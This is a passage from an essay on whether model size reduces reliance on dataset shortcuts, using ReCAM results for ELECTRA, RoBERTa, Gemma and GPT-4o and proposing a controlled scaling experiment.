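| Fourth place in 2021 | Test | 87.9% | 14.3 |
| ELECTRA-large, Alhazmi and Jiang | Validation | 85.9% | 12.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, IIE-NLP-Eyas team | Validation | 82.1% | 8.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, Alhazmi and Jiang | Validation | 64.5% | −9.1 |

The winner was the best of 23 entries, according to Zheng and colleagues, and its developers had also pretrained it further on news. The fourth-placed team, described in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), scored seven points lower. Gemma answered the validation questions, so the first two rows also compare scores on different questions.

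The fine-tuned models had over 3,000 training questions, while the prompted models had at most two examples. Two examples raised Gemma's score by 8.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 6.5. Such large gains from so few examples suggest that the models were still learning what the task required. GPT-4o, presumably the largest of the prompted models, was given no examples. Its zero-shot score was 1.4 points below GPT-4o-mini's, a difference of about 12 questions out of 837.

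The two kinds of model also receive the task in different formats. Fine-tuned models process the summary five times, each time with a different option in the gap, and score each version. Prompted models are given the options as a numbered list and must reply with one digit, so they cannot write out any reasoning. *NEUer at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021), by another team in the competition, argues that a model loses useful information when the options are not placed in the sentence.

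ELECTRA may also have an advantage because its pretraining closely resembles the ReCAM task. It is trained on a huge scale to spot which words in a text a second network has replaced, and in ReCAM it must pick the original word from five options. This could explain why it beats RoBERTa, a model of similar size. It is less clear how much fine-tuning added, because Alhazmi and Jiang describe training the whole network but list ELECTRA's 334 million weights as not trainable.

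Some answers depend on which word the summary's writer happened to choose. One item has the summary "Abenomics: The ___ and the risks" above an article on Japan's economic policy. The right answer is "objectives", but a competent reader could defend "chances", which is also an option. A model trained on thousands of such summaries can learn which words their writers prefer.

The experiment also does not show that abstractness is the difficulty. That would require the same models, under the same prompt, to do better on a matched set of questions with concrete words missing. Alhazmi and Jiang showed that some models from 2024 and earlier did worse with brief prompts than ELECTRA did after training. The best open model among them had 9 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune any of the large models. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the result reflects a weakness of language models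 or a lack of preparation.

### What ReCAM's transfer task controls for

ReCAM includes a partial control for adaptation to the dataset. Its first part tests words for things nobody can see or touch, such as "economy". Its second part tests general words, such as "vertebrate" as opposed to "monkey". In the third part, a model trains on one kind of word and is tested on the other.

ELECTRA scored 85.9% and 88.0% on the first two parts and 89.1% on the transfer task, so it had not merely learned which words of one kind tend to be correct answers. RoBERTa's transfer score, 68.5%, was also close to its scores on the other two parts, and ELECTRA kept its lead of about 20 points.

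The extra attention layer that Alhazmi and Jiang designed did less well, adding 4.1 and 3.4 points on the first two parts but only 1.5 in transfer. A gain of 1.5 points is roughly 13 questions, too few to be sure that the benefit shrank in transfer, or that there was any. If it did shrink that much, more than half of the benefit could have been specific to one kind of word.

The control is only partial because both parts come from the same organisers and use gaps in news summaries with five options. A model could therefore carry over what it learned about any habits of the summary writers or any flaws in the wrong options. The transfer task also can't show the effect of size until someone trains larger models on it. If a fine-tuned Gemma matched ELECTRA on the first part and beat it in transfer, that would favour the view that larger models rely less on the dataset.

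### A design that isolates size

The studies above each control some of what matters. Murray and colleagues' models shared their fine-tuning data but took no reading test. The option-length experiment compared sizes within a family but involved no fine-tuning, and Tu and colleagues had only two sizes of each model. A complete test on a reading benchmark would have four parts:

1. Choose one family of models whose developers trained every size on the same text with the same recipe, and use at least four sizes.
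2. Fine-tune every size on the same questions, with several seeds and a separate search for the learning rate at each size.
3. Run every control at every size: passages removed (with retraining), edited passages, newly written questions and other datasets.
4. Test every size without fine-tuning as well, using at least two prompt formats.

The restriction to one family matters because data, architecture and training recipe all differ between families. For this reason, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), a study of whether models follow their own written reasoning, draws conclusions about size only within families. In the mGPT and Qwen families above, size seemed to have opposite effects, though on different tests. At least four sizes are needed because a trend can depend on a single model, as it did with OPT on classification.

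Gopher's developers fine-tuned models of several sizes and found that the best learning rate fell as the number of trained parameters rose, at least where models began to overfit. Using the same rate for every size would therefore favour some sizes over others. Testers should also keep training until scores on the edited questions level off, since BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising long after its ordinary score had stopped improving. To save money, they could use LoRA at every size, since Awadalla and colleagues found that it transfers about as well as full fine-tuning.

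Suppose the smallest and largest models in such a test had these scores:

| Test after fine-tuning | Smallest | Largest | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 66% | 86% | 20 points |
| Passage removed, models retrained | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| Edited passages | 50% | 77% | 27 |
| Another dataset | 45% | 68% | 23 |

Clues in the original questions cannot explain the larger model's lead, although the second row alone would suggest that the larger model is better at exploiting them. The lead grows when edits make the clues misleading, and it persists on another dataset.

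The largest model's lead over the smallest is much better supported than the claim that it relied less on the shortcut, which depends on how the loss is measured. The edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 16 points and the largest's by 9. But the odds of a correct answer fell by nearly half for both, from 1.94 to 1.0 for the smallest and from 6.1 to 3.3 for the largest. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results.

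They also need questions that leave the largest model room to improve. In the study of written reasoning, the largest models already scored close to the maximum, which hid any further effect of size. RACE would have the same problem with the best models of 2026.
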